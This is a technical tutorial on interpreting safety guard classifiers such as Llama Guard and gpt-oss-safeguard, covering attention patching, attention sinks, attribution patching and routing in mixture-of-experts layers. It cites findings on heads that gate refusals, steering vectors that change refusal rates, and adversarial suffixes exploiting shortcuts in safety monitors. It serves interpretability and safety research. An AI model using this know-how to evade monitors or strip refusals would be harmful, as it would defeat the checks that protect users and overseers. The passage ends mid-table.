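The attention map shows a(i, j) but not v or W. This invented head at the readout position shows how much the omission can matter. The third column is the amount the head would add to the margin m if it put all its weight on that row's position.

| Position | Weight | Effect on m at full weight | Actual contribution to m |
|---|---|---|---|
| first token | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
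| "bomb" | 0.15 | 8 | 1.20 |
| all other tokens | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The word "bomb" receives 15% of the attention but supplies 90% of what the head adds to the margin, while the first token receives 80% and supplies 6%. A large value can also contribute nothing if W maps it to a direction that no later component uses.

The value at "bomb" may also reflect earlier tokens, such as the policy in Llama Guard's prompt, and a head that attends to a full stop may be retrieving a summary of the preceding sentence.

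### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which predates language models like today's guards, tested whether attention weights indicate which inputs matter for a prediction. Across several language tasks, the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance. Very different weights could also give equivalent predictions. The formula for a head's output suggests one way this can happen. If two positions hold similar values, weight can move between them without changing the output much.

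In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace that their claim depends on the definition of explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They worked with recurrent neural networks and proposed four tests, including a comparison with uniform weights and a check on how much the weights vary between training runs. They found alternative attention distributions, but these did poorly on a simple diagnostic that reused frozen attention weights. They concluded that Jain and Wallace had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation.

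*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out that both sides mostly used "explanation" in a narrow sense, to mean a faithful ranking of the input tokens by importance. The paper recommended saliency methods over attention because they aim to produce that ranking. For a guard with a thousand heads, it is more useful to ask narrower questions that patching can answer, such as whether the position one head attends to affects the verdict on a particular pair of prompts.

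### Patching the output, the pattern or the values

Patching a head's whole output replaces its weighted sum of values with the one from the source run. This tests whether the difference in the head's output contributes to the difference in verdict, but not whether the head's attention is responsible. A pattern patch replaces only the attention weights and keeps the base run's values, so it tests whether it matters that the head attends to different positions in the two runs. A value patch keeps the base run's weights and replaces the values, so it tests whether the content at those positions matters.

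These patches can give quite different results. For example, a head might split its attention between the first token, which has a value of 0, and the word "bomb" or "cake". In the bomb run, the word has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 5, so the head's output is 0.8 × 5 = 4.0. In the cake run, the weight is 0.2 and the value is 1, so the output is 0.2. The table assumes that m changes in proportion to this head's output and depends on nothing else.

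| Pasted from the other run | Output in the bomb run | Recovery | Output in the cake run | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4.0 | 0.00 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| attention weights | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| values | 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| whole output | 0.2 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.00 |

The head multiplies attention weight by value. In the bomb run, lowering either one removes most of the output, so each seems to account for about four fifths of the effect. In the cake run, raising either one alone has little effect. A study that patched in only one direction could report that the attention pattern explains 79% or 16% of the verdict gap, depending on the direction, so both directions are worth reporting.

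A pattern patch also requires the two prompts to align more closely than an output patch does. The attention weights at the readout position form a list with one entry per earlier token, so the prompts must have the same length and their tokens must correspond. An output patch at the readout position needs only that one position to match.

The patch also has to go in before the layer's output matrix, because that matrix mixes all the heads together and no slice of the result belongs to a single head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that tried to disable a head by zeroing a head-sized slice of the attention block's final output. Huang compared this with zeroing the correct slice, before the output matrix, for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a task where the model had to repeat a sequence of words. The two sets of effects had a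 correlation of 0.057, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap.

To catch this error, Huang's code checks that the intervention changes only the requested head's slice of the output matrix's input. Pasting a run's own activation back in would miss the error, because restoring any slice to its own value changes nothing.

With the correct method, disabling the top five heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 on new examples, compared with 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. These heads probably matter for many tasks, not just copying. Huang also measured their effect on arithmetic, and their extra effect on copying compared with arithmetic was not clearly larger than that of random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun).

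### When the two attention maps look the same

If a head always attends to the object of the request, its weight on "bomb" in one run equals its weight on "cake" in the other. Patching its attention pattern from one run into the other then has no effect, even if the verdict depends entirely on the information this head takes from that word. The null result shows only that the verdicts don't differ because of a difference in this head's attention pattern.

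A researcher can test whether the head needs to read the word by blocking the connection. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) blocked attention from the output position to one input token in a transformer that writes its answers digit by digit. Setting the attention scores to −10⁹ before the softmax made the attention weight zero. The block was extended to more and more layers, starting from either end of the network, to find the layers at which the output needed access to the token.

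Blocking a position also raises the remaining weights, as *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains. If the blocked position had weight r, every other weight is divided by 1 − r. For the head in the first table, blocking "bomb" raises the first token's weight from 0.80 to 0.94 and lowers the head's contribution to m from 1.33 to 0.15. The redistribution hardly matters here, but it would if another position had a large value.

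The same paper warns that later tokens may already contain information from the blocked text. Information about "bomb" could still reach a guard's readout position through a template token that attended to that word in an earlier layer. If blocking one connection has little effect, the information may have arrived by another route.

*Represented Is Not Computed* also kept the connection but changed what it carries. It replaced one token's keys and values with those from another prompt's run, but only for the output position. Every other position still received the originals. Replacing the keys can change the attention weights as well as the content, so a test of the content alone would replace only the values.

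### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their attention on a token that seems irrelevant to the task, known as an attention sink. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes this as common in language models, with the first token receiving disproportionate attention regardless of content. Softmax weights have to add up to 1, so a head must still put its attention somewhere when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place because every later position can attend to it.

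*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) distinguishes two functions of attention sinks that look the same on an attention map. A head can use a sink to do nothing by attending to a position whose value is close to zero. It can also use a sink to broadcast by adding the same substantial value to many positions.

They prove a bound for the first case. If a head puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on the sink, its output has length at most δ, and no value is longer than V, then the sink's value satisfies

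‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε).

The other positions together contribute at most εV, so they can't cancel a large value at the sink. If a head puts 90% of its weight on the sink, its output has length at most 0.1, and its values have length at most 5, then the sink's value has length at most 0.67.

Researchers found both functions of attention sinks in pretrained vision transformers and tested them by intervention. For sinks with near-zero values, setting the value to zero or swapping in another sink's value barely changed the final representations. Removing the attention to the sink, or giving it an ordinary token's value, disrupted them much more. Removing a broadcasting sink's contribution also disrupted the representations, but replacing its value with another sink's had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's.

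The first table shows that an attention sink can add almost nothing to a head's contribution to m and still control how strongly the head responds to other tokens. Setting the value of the sink, here the first token, to zero lowers the contribution from 1.33 to 1.25. Removing all attention to that token raises the contribution to 6.25, because the weight on "bomb" rises from 0.15 to 0.75.

#### Why patching the first token fails

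In a causal decoder, the first token never receives information from any other token, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes. A guard's template usually makes this token the same in every prompt, and patching its state then gives a recovery of exactly 0 by the identical-prefix rule. This holds even if the token is an essential attention sink that the heads use very differently in the two runs, because the amount of attention it receives depends on the queries at later positions.

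A first-token sink in an ordinary decoder can therefore pass only a constant to later positions. It cannot gather information about the prompt, unlike sinks in vision transformers, where every position can attend to every other. *BOS Summary* lets the first token attend to the rest of the prompt, so the identical-prefix rule would not apply to a model modified in that way.

Testing a sink requires changing the attention weights. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image generators, adds log η to the sink's score before the softmax. This multiplies the sink's weight by η and rescales all the weights to add up to 1, so the other tokens' weights stay in the same proportion to one another. With η = 0.25, the first token's weight in the table falls from 0.80 to 0.50, and the head's contribution to m rises from 1.33 to 3.18.

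The reverse intervention switches attention off. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) redirected the last token's attention to the attention sink, one group of layers at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, doing this around layer 17 improved performance on negated statements, so attention in those layers had been hurting performance.

Sinks can dominate the results of pattern patches. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) pasted attention weights from a model that had acquired an ability into an earlier version of the same model, keeping the earlier version's values. Many of the heads with the largest effects were sinks or were becoming sinks. Their patterns mattered because of how much attention went to the first token, not necessarily because of which word they read.

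A guard study could separate these effects with two pattern patches. One would paste in only the sink's share from the source run and keep the base run's proportions among the other tokens. The other would keep the base run's sink share and paste in the source run's proportions. In the bomb and cake example, the head attends only to the word and the first token, so the entire effect of the pattern patch comes from the sink's share.

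The cause of a sink in a particular guard is less certain. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), removing the first position's encoding cut the average attention weight on that position to 3% of its normal level, but blanking out the token's identity left the sink intact. GPT-2 adds position vectors to its token embeddings. Llama and Qwen models encode position differently, so their sinks may have a different cause.

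#### The learned term in gpt-oss models

The gpt-oss models, including the gpt-oss-safeguard guards, have a sink that is not a token. Each head has a learned number b that appears only in the denominator of the softmax. With s(i, j) as the attention score,

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(b) + Σₙ exp(s(i, n))].

Adding exp(b) to the softmax denominator is equivalent to adding a position with a score of b and a value of zero. If exp(b) is four times the sum of the real tokens' exponentiated scores, those tokens share 20% of the weight, and the head's output is a fifth of what it would be without the term. An attention map that rescales the real tokens' weights to add up to 1 doesn't show this reduction.

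This sink has no state to paste, because b is a parameter with the same value in every run. A pattern patch can still test how the heads use the sink if the researcher pastes the weights without rescaling them. Changing b is the equivalent of changing η, and a very large negative b restores the ordinary softmax.

### Direct logit attribution and path patching

Patching a head's whole output measures its effect through every later component. Direct logit attribution, which Rana used to split the final logit between components, measures only what the head adds directly to the margin. Without intervening on the model, it takes the head's contribution to the residual stream at the readout position, applies the final normalization with its scale held fixed, and projects the result onto the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" vectors.

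A head can have a small direct attribution and a large causal effect. Suppose head A writes a = 1 for the bomb prompt and a = 0 for the cake prompt, a later head B copies this into b, and

m = 0.5a + 5.5b − 3.

The margin is +3 for the bomb prompt and −3 for the cake prompt. Direct attribution assigns 0.5 of this 6-point gap to A and 5.5 to B. But pasting A's output from the cake run into the bomb run also changes B's contribution, so the margin falls to −3, a recovery of 1.

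Path patching splits this total effect into routes. To measure how much of A's effect passes through B:

1. Run the guard on both prompts and store all the activations.
2. Run it on the base prompt with A's output from the source run, but hold the components between A and B at their base values. Record what B now writes.
3. Run the base prompt again with A unpatched, paste in the recorded output of B, let the later layers compute as usual, and read m.

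In the example, the route through B recovers 5.5/6 = 0.92. To measure the direct route, the researcher pastes in A's source output and holds all later components at their base values, which gives 0.5/6 = 0.08. Apart from normalization, this matches the difference in A's direct attribution between the two runs. *How Language Models Process Negation* applies a version of this method to the route from each layer's attention output to the final logits.

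The effects of the routes add up to the total effect here only because the example is linear. A study also has to state whether it held the feed-forward blocks fixed, because if it didn't, the "direct" route includes paths through those blocks.

### A routing head with little direct attribution

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for attention heads that turn the detection of a sensitive topic into a refusal. The study concerns chat models, not guard models. It compared direct attribution with causal tests in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using 120 pairs, each with a sensitive prompt and a matched control.

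Frank identified head 17 in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B as a "gate" that starts the process. The head ranked 292nd of the model's 1,152 heads by direct attribution and contributed less than 1% of the total. Frank then swapped each candidate head's whole output between the paired prompts and measured how much this changed the model's likelihood of producing the opening of its answer to the control prompt. Frank expressed each change as a share of the gap between the unpatched runs.

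| Model | Gate head | Gap closed, control into sensitive | Gap closed, sensitive into control | Later heads weakened by removing the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The Qwen effect is small but unlikely to be noise. Frank multiplied the average effects in the two directions and compared the product to 10,000 versions with randomly flipped signs. None reached the observed value.

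The gap between the gate head's rank by attribution (292nd) and by patching (first) is smaller than it sounds, because Frank patched only ten heads, chosen by an earlier intervention. Its patching rank among all 1,152 heads is unknown, and its measured causal effect is only about 1%. The experiment gives good evidence that the head has some influence, but much less evidence that it is the most important head.

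The last column is better evidence that the influence is indirect. When Frank set the Qwen gate's output to zero, direct attribution fell for five of the six later heads tested. It rose for the sixth, which could be a sign of a backup head taking over. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, removing the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5%, compared with an average of 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths. The largest effect of a random head was 7.7%, not far below the gate's.

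The attention maps would have been a poor guide to effect sizes. The Qwen gate attended to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on the controls, while the later heads mostly attended to formatting tokens. But when the earlier intervention weakened a "sensitive topic" direction inside each head on 24 pairs, one of those later heads closed 8.8% of the gap and the gate closed only 1.8%. Frank also swapped whole outputs rather than attention patterns, so the swap doesn't show whether the gate's attention to the sensitive word matters.

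These results also do not translate directly into refusals. Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of 120 politically sensitive prompts, so the scores mostly reflect other differences between its answers. In Phi-4-mini, human raters found that 32 of 33 refusals remained after an intervention on the gate alone. Interventions on groups of heads in several layers had a much larger effect.

### Freezing attention while steering refusal

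*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) tests on a large scale whether steering vectors work by changing where attention heads attend (their patterns) or what they read from those positions (their values). Researchers add steering vectors to a model's residual stream to change its behaviour. The vectors in this study made three chat models more or less likely to refuse.

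For every token the model generated, they ran the model without steering and stored the attention weights. They then ran it with steering, but pasted in the stored weights at every layer. This is a pattern patch on all the affected heads at once, with the unsteered run as the source. This patch reduced the steering effect by an average of 8.83% across the three models, and by no more than 15% in any single test. Freezing the values instead reduced the effect by an average of 64%, with a range of 47% to 96%.

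Freezing the values removes both the steering vector's direct influence on them and any changes that earlier layers pass on. Cheng and colleagues isolated the direct part by subtracting the vector from the input to each head's values, which reduced the steering effect by 47% on average. Most of the effect through the values therefore seems to come directly from the vector.

This is strong evidence that a large change in refusals can occur with almost no contribution from changes in attention. Comparing the attention maps of the steered and unsteered runs would therefore have missed most of the cause. Attention may still matter, because the frozen attention weights were the ones the model normally uses on that prompt, and the heads still read from the positions those weights select.

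The result may also apply less well to a guard's verdicts on two different prompts. Cheng and colleagues used the same text in both runs and added the same vector at every position, which is unlikely to shift a head's attention from one position to another. Replacing "bomb" with "cake" changes the text at a single place, and a head that attends to dangerous words might well shift its attention. A pattern patch on a dedicated guard would show whether the result holds there.

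Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik argue in *Don't Lose Focus* that steering vectors redirect attention away from tokens that matter in the context, and that this is a main reason steering damages reasoning and retrieval. The two findings are compatible, because a shift in attention could have little effect on whether a model refuses and still make it miss a detail in a long document.

### Contributions from outside the heads

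Head patches also leave out the feed-forward blocks, which supplied about 23% of the direct attribution in Frank's Qwen3-8B experiments. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that patching four dedicated BERT-family safety classifiers traced the signal behind changed verdicts to early feed-forward blocks as well as to attention.

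## Gradient saliency compared with measured patch effects

Patching every head at every position in the Llama Guard example takes 61,440 runs for one prompt pair in one direction. Gradients can estimate all of these effects with a single backward pass, which gives the rate at which the margin m would change with each activation. The estimates are often good enough to guide a search, but they can miss a component on which the whole verdict depends.

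### Two scores from one gradient

Write a for an activation, such as a head's output at one position, and ∂m/∂a for its gradient. Gradient times input is the product of the two:

gradient times input = a · ∂m/∂a.

When *a* is a token's input embedding, researchers use the score to highlight words that seem to matter. The same formula works for any head or feed-forward block inside the model.

If a researcher replaces a with a new value a′, m changes by approximately (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a. Setting a′ to zero gives −a · ∂m/∂a, so gradient times input estimates how much m would fall if the activation were zero. To estimate a paired patch, a′ has to be the source run's activation:

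estimated change in m = (a_source − a_base) · ∂m/∂a,

with the gradient taken in the base run. This is attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed as a fast way to find candidates for exact patching.

Gradient times input and attribution patching can give very different scores. In an earlier example, a head wrote b = 5 for the bomb prompt and b = 2 for the cake prompt, and the margin was m = 2b − 7. The gradient is 2, so gradient times input in the bomb run is 10, which is how far m falls if b is set to zero. Attribution patching gives (2 − 5) × 2 = −6, which is the change in m when b is replaced with its value from the cake run. Both are exact here because m is linear in b. A head with the same gradient that wrote 5 in both runs would also score 10 on gradient times input, but 0 on attribution patching. A saliency map of the bomb prompt can therefore highlight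 words like "How" and "make" that the cake prompt shares, even though patching their embeddings would change nothing.

Attribution patching needs a forward pass on each prompt and a backward pass on the base prompt. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, compared with 61,440 for the exact sweep. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold reduction in compute.

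The estimate works best when the score responds roughly linearly to patches, as the margin mostly does according to Heimersheim and Nanda. Suppose a patch lowers the margin m perfectly linearly from +4 to −3. The gradient of the margin gives the correct change, −7. The gradient of the probability gives a fall of only 0.12, while the actual fall is 0.93.

### Saturation

Now suppose m(a) = 4 tanh(a), with a = 3 in the harmful run and a = 0 in the benign run. This curve is steep near 0 and almost flat at 3.

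| Patch | Gradient in the base run | Estimated change in m | Actual change in m |
|---|---|---|---|
| benign into harmful | 0.039 | −0.12 | −3.98 |
| harmful into benign | 4 | +12 | +3.98 |

Since the benign activation is 0, gradient times input in the harmful run also gives 0.12. Either score would put this component near the bottom of a ranking, although patching it removes the entire margin. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives a more extreme case, the function F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises F from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0.

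Estimating both directions takes only one more backward pass and can expose the problem. In the table, the two estimates differ a hundredfold in size, while the actual effects are equal and opposite. In a real guard, the actual effects may also differ between directions, so a large disagreement between the estimates doesn't prove an error, but it is a reason to measure the effects by patching the component.

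A second check adds up the attribution scores within a layer for every position from the first difference onwards. Patching in the source states at all of those positions must close the whole gap in m, so the scores should sum to that gap. If they don't, the approximation is poor at that layer. Individual scores may still be wrong even when the sum matches, because errors can cancel.

### Cancellation and saturated attention

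*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) examines two common reasons why attribution patching overlooks important components. The paper is named after its improved version of the method.

One source of error is cancellation between a head's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a head adds 10 to m directly, but a later layer responds by subtracting 9, so the head's total effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the later layer's response by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

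Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute scores. In a 32-layer model, blocking the layer that subtracts 9.9 gives a score of 10. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other 30 layers gives 0.1. These scores add up to 13, which their formula divides by 31 to give 0.42. That is still too low, but it moves the head up the ranking. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so the score no longer shows whether the head pushes the verdict towards "safe" or "unsafe".

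The other reason is saturated attention, which mainly affects patches to queries and keys because they feed directly into a softmax. Suppose a head's weight on "bomb" is 0.999, and a patch to the key there lowers the attention score by 10. The weight falls to 0.043, but the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.010. Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, then multiply the change in the attention weights by the gradient of m with respect to those weights. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

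The correction covers only the first softmax after the patch, but a patch to a head's output can still saturate attention in later layers. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. A gradient in the base run gives little sign that the weight could increase this much.

### Normalization

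Gradient times input fails for the state that determines the verdict. After the last layer, the model normalizes the state at the readout position, which removes its length. Doubling the state therefore leaves m unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the normalization. The derivative of m along the state, and hence gradient times input, is almost exactly zero for every prompt and verdict.

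Attribution patching can have the same problem. Suppose a state has two coordinates and the margin is m = 4x/√(x² + y²). The base state is (1, 0), with m = 4, and the source state is (−0.6, 0.8), with m = −2.4. Both derivatives are zero at the base state, so the estimated effect is 0, but the actual effect is −6.4. If the researcher treats the denominator as a constant during the backward pass, the gradient becomes (4, 0) and the estimate is exactly −6.4.

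Freezing the denominator works perfectly here because both states have the same length. Kramár and colleagues analysed a similar toy case and found that it generally helps when the two states point in very different directions, but often hurts when they are close, so it is better suited to whole residual-stream states than to single heads. They did not test it on a real model.

In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) also hold attention weights and parts of the activation functions constant in the backward pass, without changing the forward pass. This still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. They compared the scores with exact patching in eight general language models, using 100 pairs of sentences like those about John and Mary. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for their method. The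 gains were largest for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream.

Holding attention weights constant makes the score leave out any effect that works by changing where later heads attend. The omitted effect may often be small, since whole-state patches in *Whose Effect Is It?* kept 0.90 of their effect when the attention weights were frozen. It could be larger if replacing "bomb" with "cake" makes a guard's heads attend elsewhere.

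### Gradients along the whole path

Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with saturation by averaging gradients between two points instead of using only one. Applied to a patch, it gives

change in m = (a_source − a_base) · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂a dt,

where the gradient is taken at a_base + t(a_source − a_base). If only this activation moves, the integral equals the exact patch effect. In practice the researcher averages over a few points. For the tanh example, five evenly spaced gradients give 3.98, the correct answer to two decimal places.

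The original method attributes a prediction to input features, with an all-zero embedding as the suggested starting point for text. For a guard, that compares the prompt with a blank input that no user could send. The benign prompt's embeddings are a better starting point for comparing paired prompts. But if the prompts differ in only one token, that token receives the entire gap in m by construction, so the result doesn't show which heads matter.

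Applying the method to each head separately is expensive because each head needs its own path. At ten steps, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the cost for an 8-billion-parameter model at about 25 GPU-days per task. They propose adding a term for the curvature of m:

corrected estimate = δ · ∂m/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is a_source − a_base and H is the matrix of second derivatives. They also split the patch into several smaller steps and correct each one.

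The table shows their average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. All the models are general language models.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
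| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too expensive |

On factual prompts, integrated gradients had an error of 41% after ten steps, which is surprising because they must converge to the exact effect with enough steps. Either m changes very abruptly along the path, or the estimates and the patches did not measure quite the same thing. The second explanation is more plausible because the five-step correction has almost the same error. The team also measured log-probability and, on these prompts, replaced one token at random, so the figures may not apply to the margin on a matched pair.

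Zhang and Wang flag an estimate as possibly unreliable when the ratio of the curvature term to the original estimate exceeds 0.3. In the tanh example, the ratio is 2.98. The correction only raises the estimate from 0.12 to 0.47, so this component still needs an exact patch. In Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of estimates with a relative error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had an error that large.

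The correction probably does not save any computation, because it needs at least one extra backward pass for each component, whereas an exact patch needs only one forward pass.

### How well the rankings hold up

When searching for the components with the largest effects, ranking them correctly matters more than the size of each estimate. Kramár and colleagues measured search efficiency in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters by counting the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest exact effects. Attribution patching was more efficient than every alternative they tried, including patching components in groups, and their corrections improved it further. GradDrop, one of those corrections, helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

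They mostly patched from a reference prompt into the prompt that shows the behaviour. For an unsafe verdict, this corresponds to patching from a benign prompt into a harmful one. In the opposite direction, the rankings were noticeably worse on the sentences about names, and they could not satisfactorily explain why. Estimates for harmful-into-benign patches may therefore need more exact checks.

Individual errors can still affect conclusions. Zhang and Wang found that one GPT-2 head known to detect repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. A researcher who checked only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have missed it.

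Other results vary widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored connections between components and found that gradient estimates matched exact patching fairly weakly (R² = 0.27) and overestimated effects about twofold. In preliminary tests for *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of errors in balancing parentheses, gradient methods that score connections did not find a set of components that could reproduce the model's behaviour, so the team used exact patching. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods in models that control robots. In one, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089 and not statistically significant.

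These comparisons suggest that gradient rankings are most useful for heads and neurons, though none of them used a dedicated guard model. Nanda found that attribution patching worked decently for head outputs but badly for residual-stream states, which also take much less compute to patch exactly.

### Earlier sanity checks

Before researchers routinely compared gradients with patches, they had few ways to tell whether a saliency map was right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained model's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer. If the map barely changes, it can't be showing what the model learned. The second trains a model on shuffled labels and compares its map with the original model's.

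Some popular methods failed these tests. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, names Guided Backpropagation, which alters the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on Guided Backpropagation. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the backward pass unmodified produced different saliency maps when the model's weights were randomized.

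*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes also depends on the task. On tasks designed to control for this, ordinary and guided backpropagation both passed. The paper also points out that the correct saliency map is unknown. For an internal activation, patching gives a correct answer to the narrower question of how much m changes under a particular replacement. Comparing gradient scores with exact patches is therefore a stricter test than randomizing the weights, particularly for methods like RelP that modify the backward pass.

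### Rank, patch, then sample the rest

A practical search first ranks all candidates by attribution patching on m, in both directions. The researcher then runs exact patches on the top candidates and on any whose two estimates disagree badly. This removes false positives, but it can't reveal important components with low gradient rankings. Finding those requires exact patches on a random sample of the remaining candidates.

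For the 61,440 combinations of head and position in the Llama Guard example, a researcher could patch the top 1,000 and a random 300 of the rest, about 2% of the full sweep. If none of the 300 has a recovery above 0.05, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of the remaining candidates do, though that could be as many as about 600. A small random sample can therefore show that the ranking is generally sound without ruling out that it missed a few important candidates.

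Kramár and colleagues get more information from each run by patching random groups of the remaining components together. For each component, they compare the average effect of the groups that include it with that of the groups that don't, and calculate an upper limit on its possible effect. If each component had a 1% chance of inclusion, each run would patch about 600 of the candidates here. The method relies on effects being roughly additive, so it can miss components that matter only in combination.

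The sample can also correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, sort components into eight equal groups by estimate size and patch the same number from each. They add the median error in this sample to every estimate they have not checked, then use the remaining computing time to patch the top-ranked components. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only top-ranked neurons. Samples of 32 or 64 neurons were enough to achieve most of this reduction.

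The sample used to correct the estimates has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues used the median error of the top-ranked neurons to correct the estimates for the others, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on the sentences about names. Even a good correction adds the same amount to every unchecked estimate, so it does little to identify individual components that the ranking missed. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects on Gemma.

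## Patching experts and written reasoning in mixture-of-experts guards

An attention head runs on every token, so its output exists in both the source run and the base run. In mixture-of-experts models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard guards, a router selects only a few of each layer's experts for each token, so an expert may run on the bomb prompt but not on the cake prompt. The gpt-oss-safeguard models also write their reasoning before the label, so a patch can change the verdict by changing that text.

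### What a layer of experts computes

Let x be the input to a layer's experts at one token position. The router multiplies x by a matrix R, which gives one score r_e per expert, and keeps the set S of the k experts with the highest scores. It converts their scores into weights,

w_e = exp(r_e) / Σ_{j in S} exp(r_j),

and the layer adds the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs to the residual stream:

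layer output = Σ_{e in S} w_e f_e(x),

where f_e is the feed-forward network of expert e. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, selects 2 of 8 experts in each layer. The gpt-oss models select 4 of 32 or 4 of 128, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes.

The weights add up to 1, so changing one selected expert's score changes the weights of the others too. If four selected experts have equal scores, each has a weight of 0.25. Raising one score by 1 gives that expert 0.48 and leaves 0.17 for each of the others. Some models apply the softmax to all the experts before selecting any. *RARE* (2026), a paper on steering mixture-of-experts models, describes this version. In these models, raising an unselected expert's score lowers the selected experts' weights even if the router still doesn't select it.

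### Why selection counts do not measure effects

A routing count doesn't measure what an expert writes. Direct logit attribution gives the expert's contribution to the margin m as w_e g_e, where the projected output g_e is the component of f_e(x) along the margin direction.

In this invented layer, the router selects two experts per token.

| Expert | Cake prompt: weight, projected output | Bomb prompt: weight, projected output | Change in contribution to m |
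|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, −1 | 0.7, +2 | 2.10 |
| B | not selected | 0.3, +0.3 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.3, −0.2 | not selected | 0.06 |

The router uses expert A equally on both prompts, so a routing count gives A a difference of zero. But A's output moves from −1 to +2, which shifts the margin by 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, or 93% of the layer's direct effect. The count would flag expert B because the router selects it only on harmful text, but B shifts the margin by only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Counting weights instead of selections would still give A a difference of zero, because its weight is the same in both runs.

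*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) measures projected outputs like these in OLMoE-1B-7B, a general language model. It first describes each expert in words, then generates prompts on which the expert should promote a certain word if the description is right. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to that word in its layer. In 80% of cases, the router did not select the expert on prompts written for other experts. The paper calls this causal attribution, but it is direct logit attribution, which involves no intervention.

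### Four patches for a layer of experts

A researcher can patch a layer of experts in at least four ways. For a benign-into-harmful patch, they are:

- **Whole layer output.** Paste in the weighted sum from the cake run. This tests the layer but cannot show which expert matters.
- **One expert's weighted contribution.** Replace w_e f_e(x) with its value from the cake run. This combines changes in the expert's weight with changes in its output.
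- **Router weights alone.** Use the cake run's selection and weights, but let the experts process the bomb run's input. This tests the routing.
- **One expert's output with the weights held fixed.** Replace f_e(x) and keep the bomb run's weights. This tests what the expert computes.

The table shows the direct effect of each patch on m in the invented layer. In the last column, A and C instead each have a weight of 0.5 on the cake prompt. Patching the router weights makes C run on the bomb prompt's input, where its projected output is assumed to be +0.1.

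| Patch | A's weight on cake is 0.7 | A's weight on cake is 0.5 |
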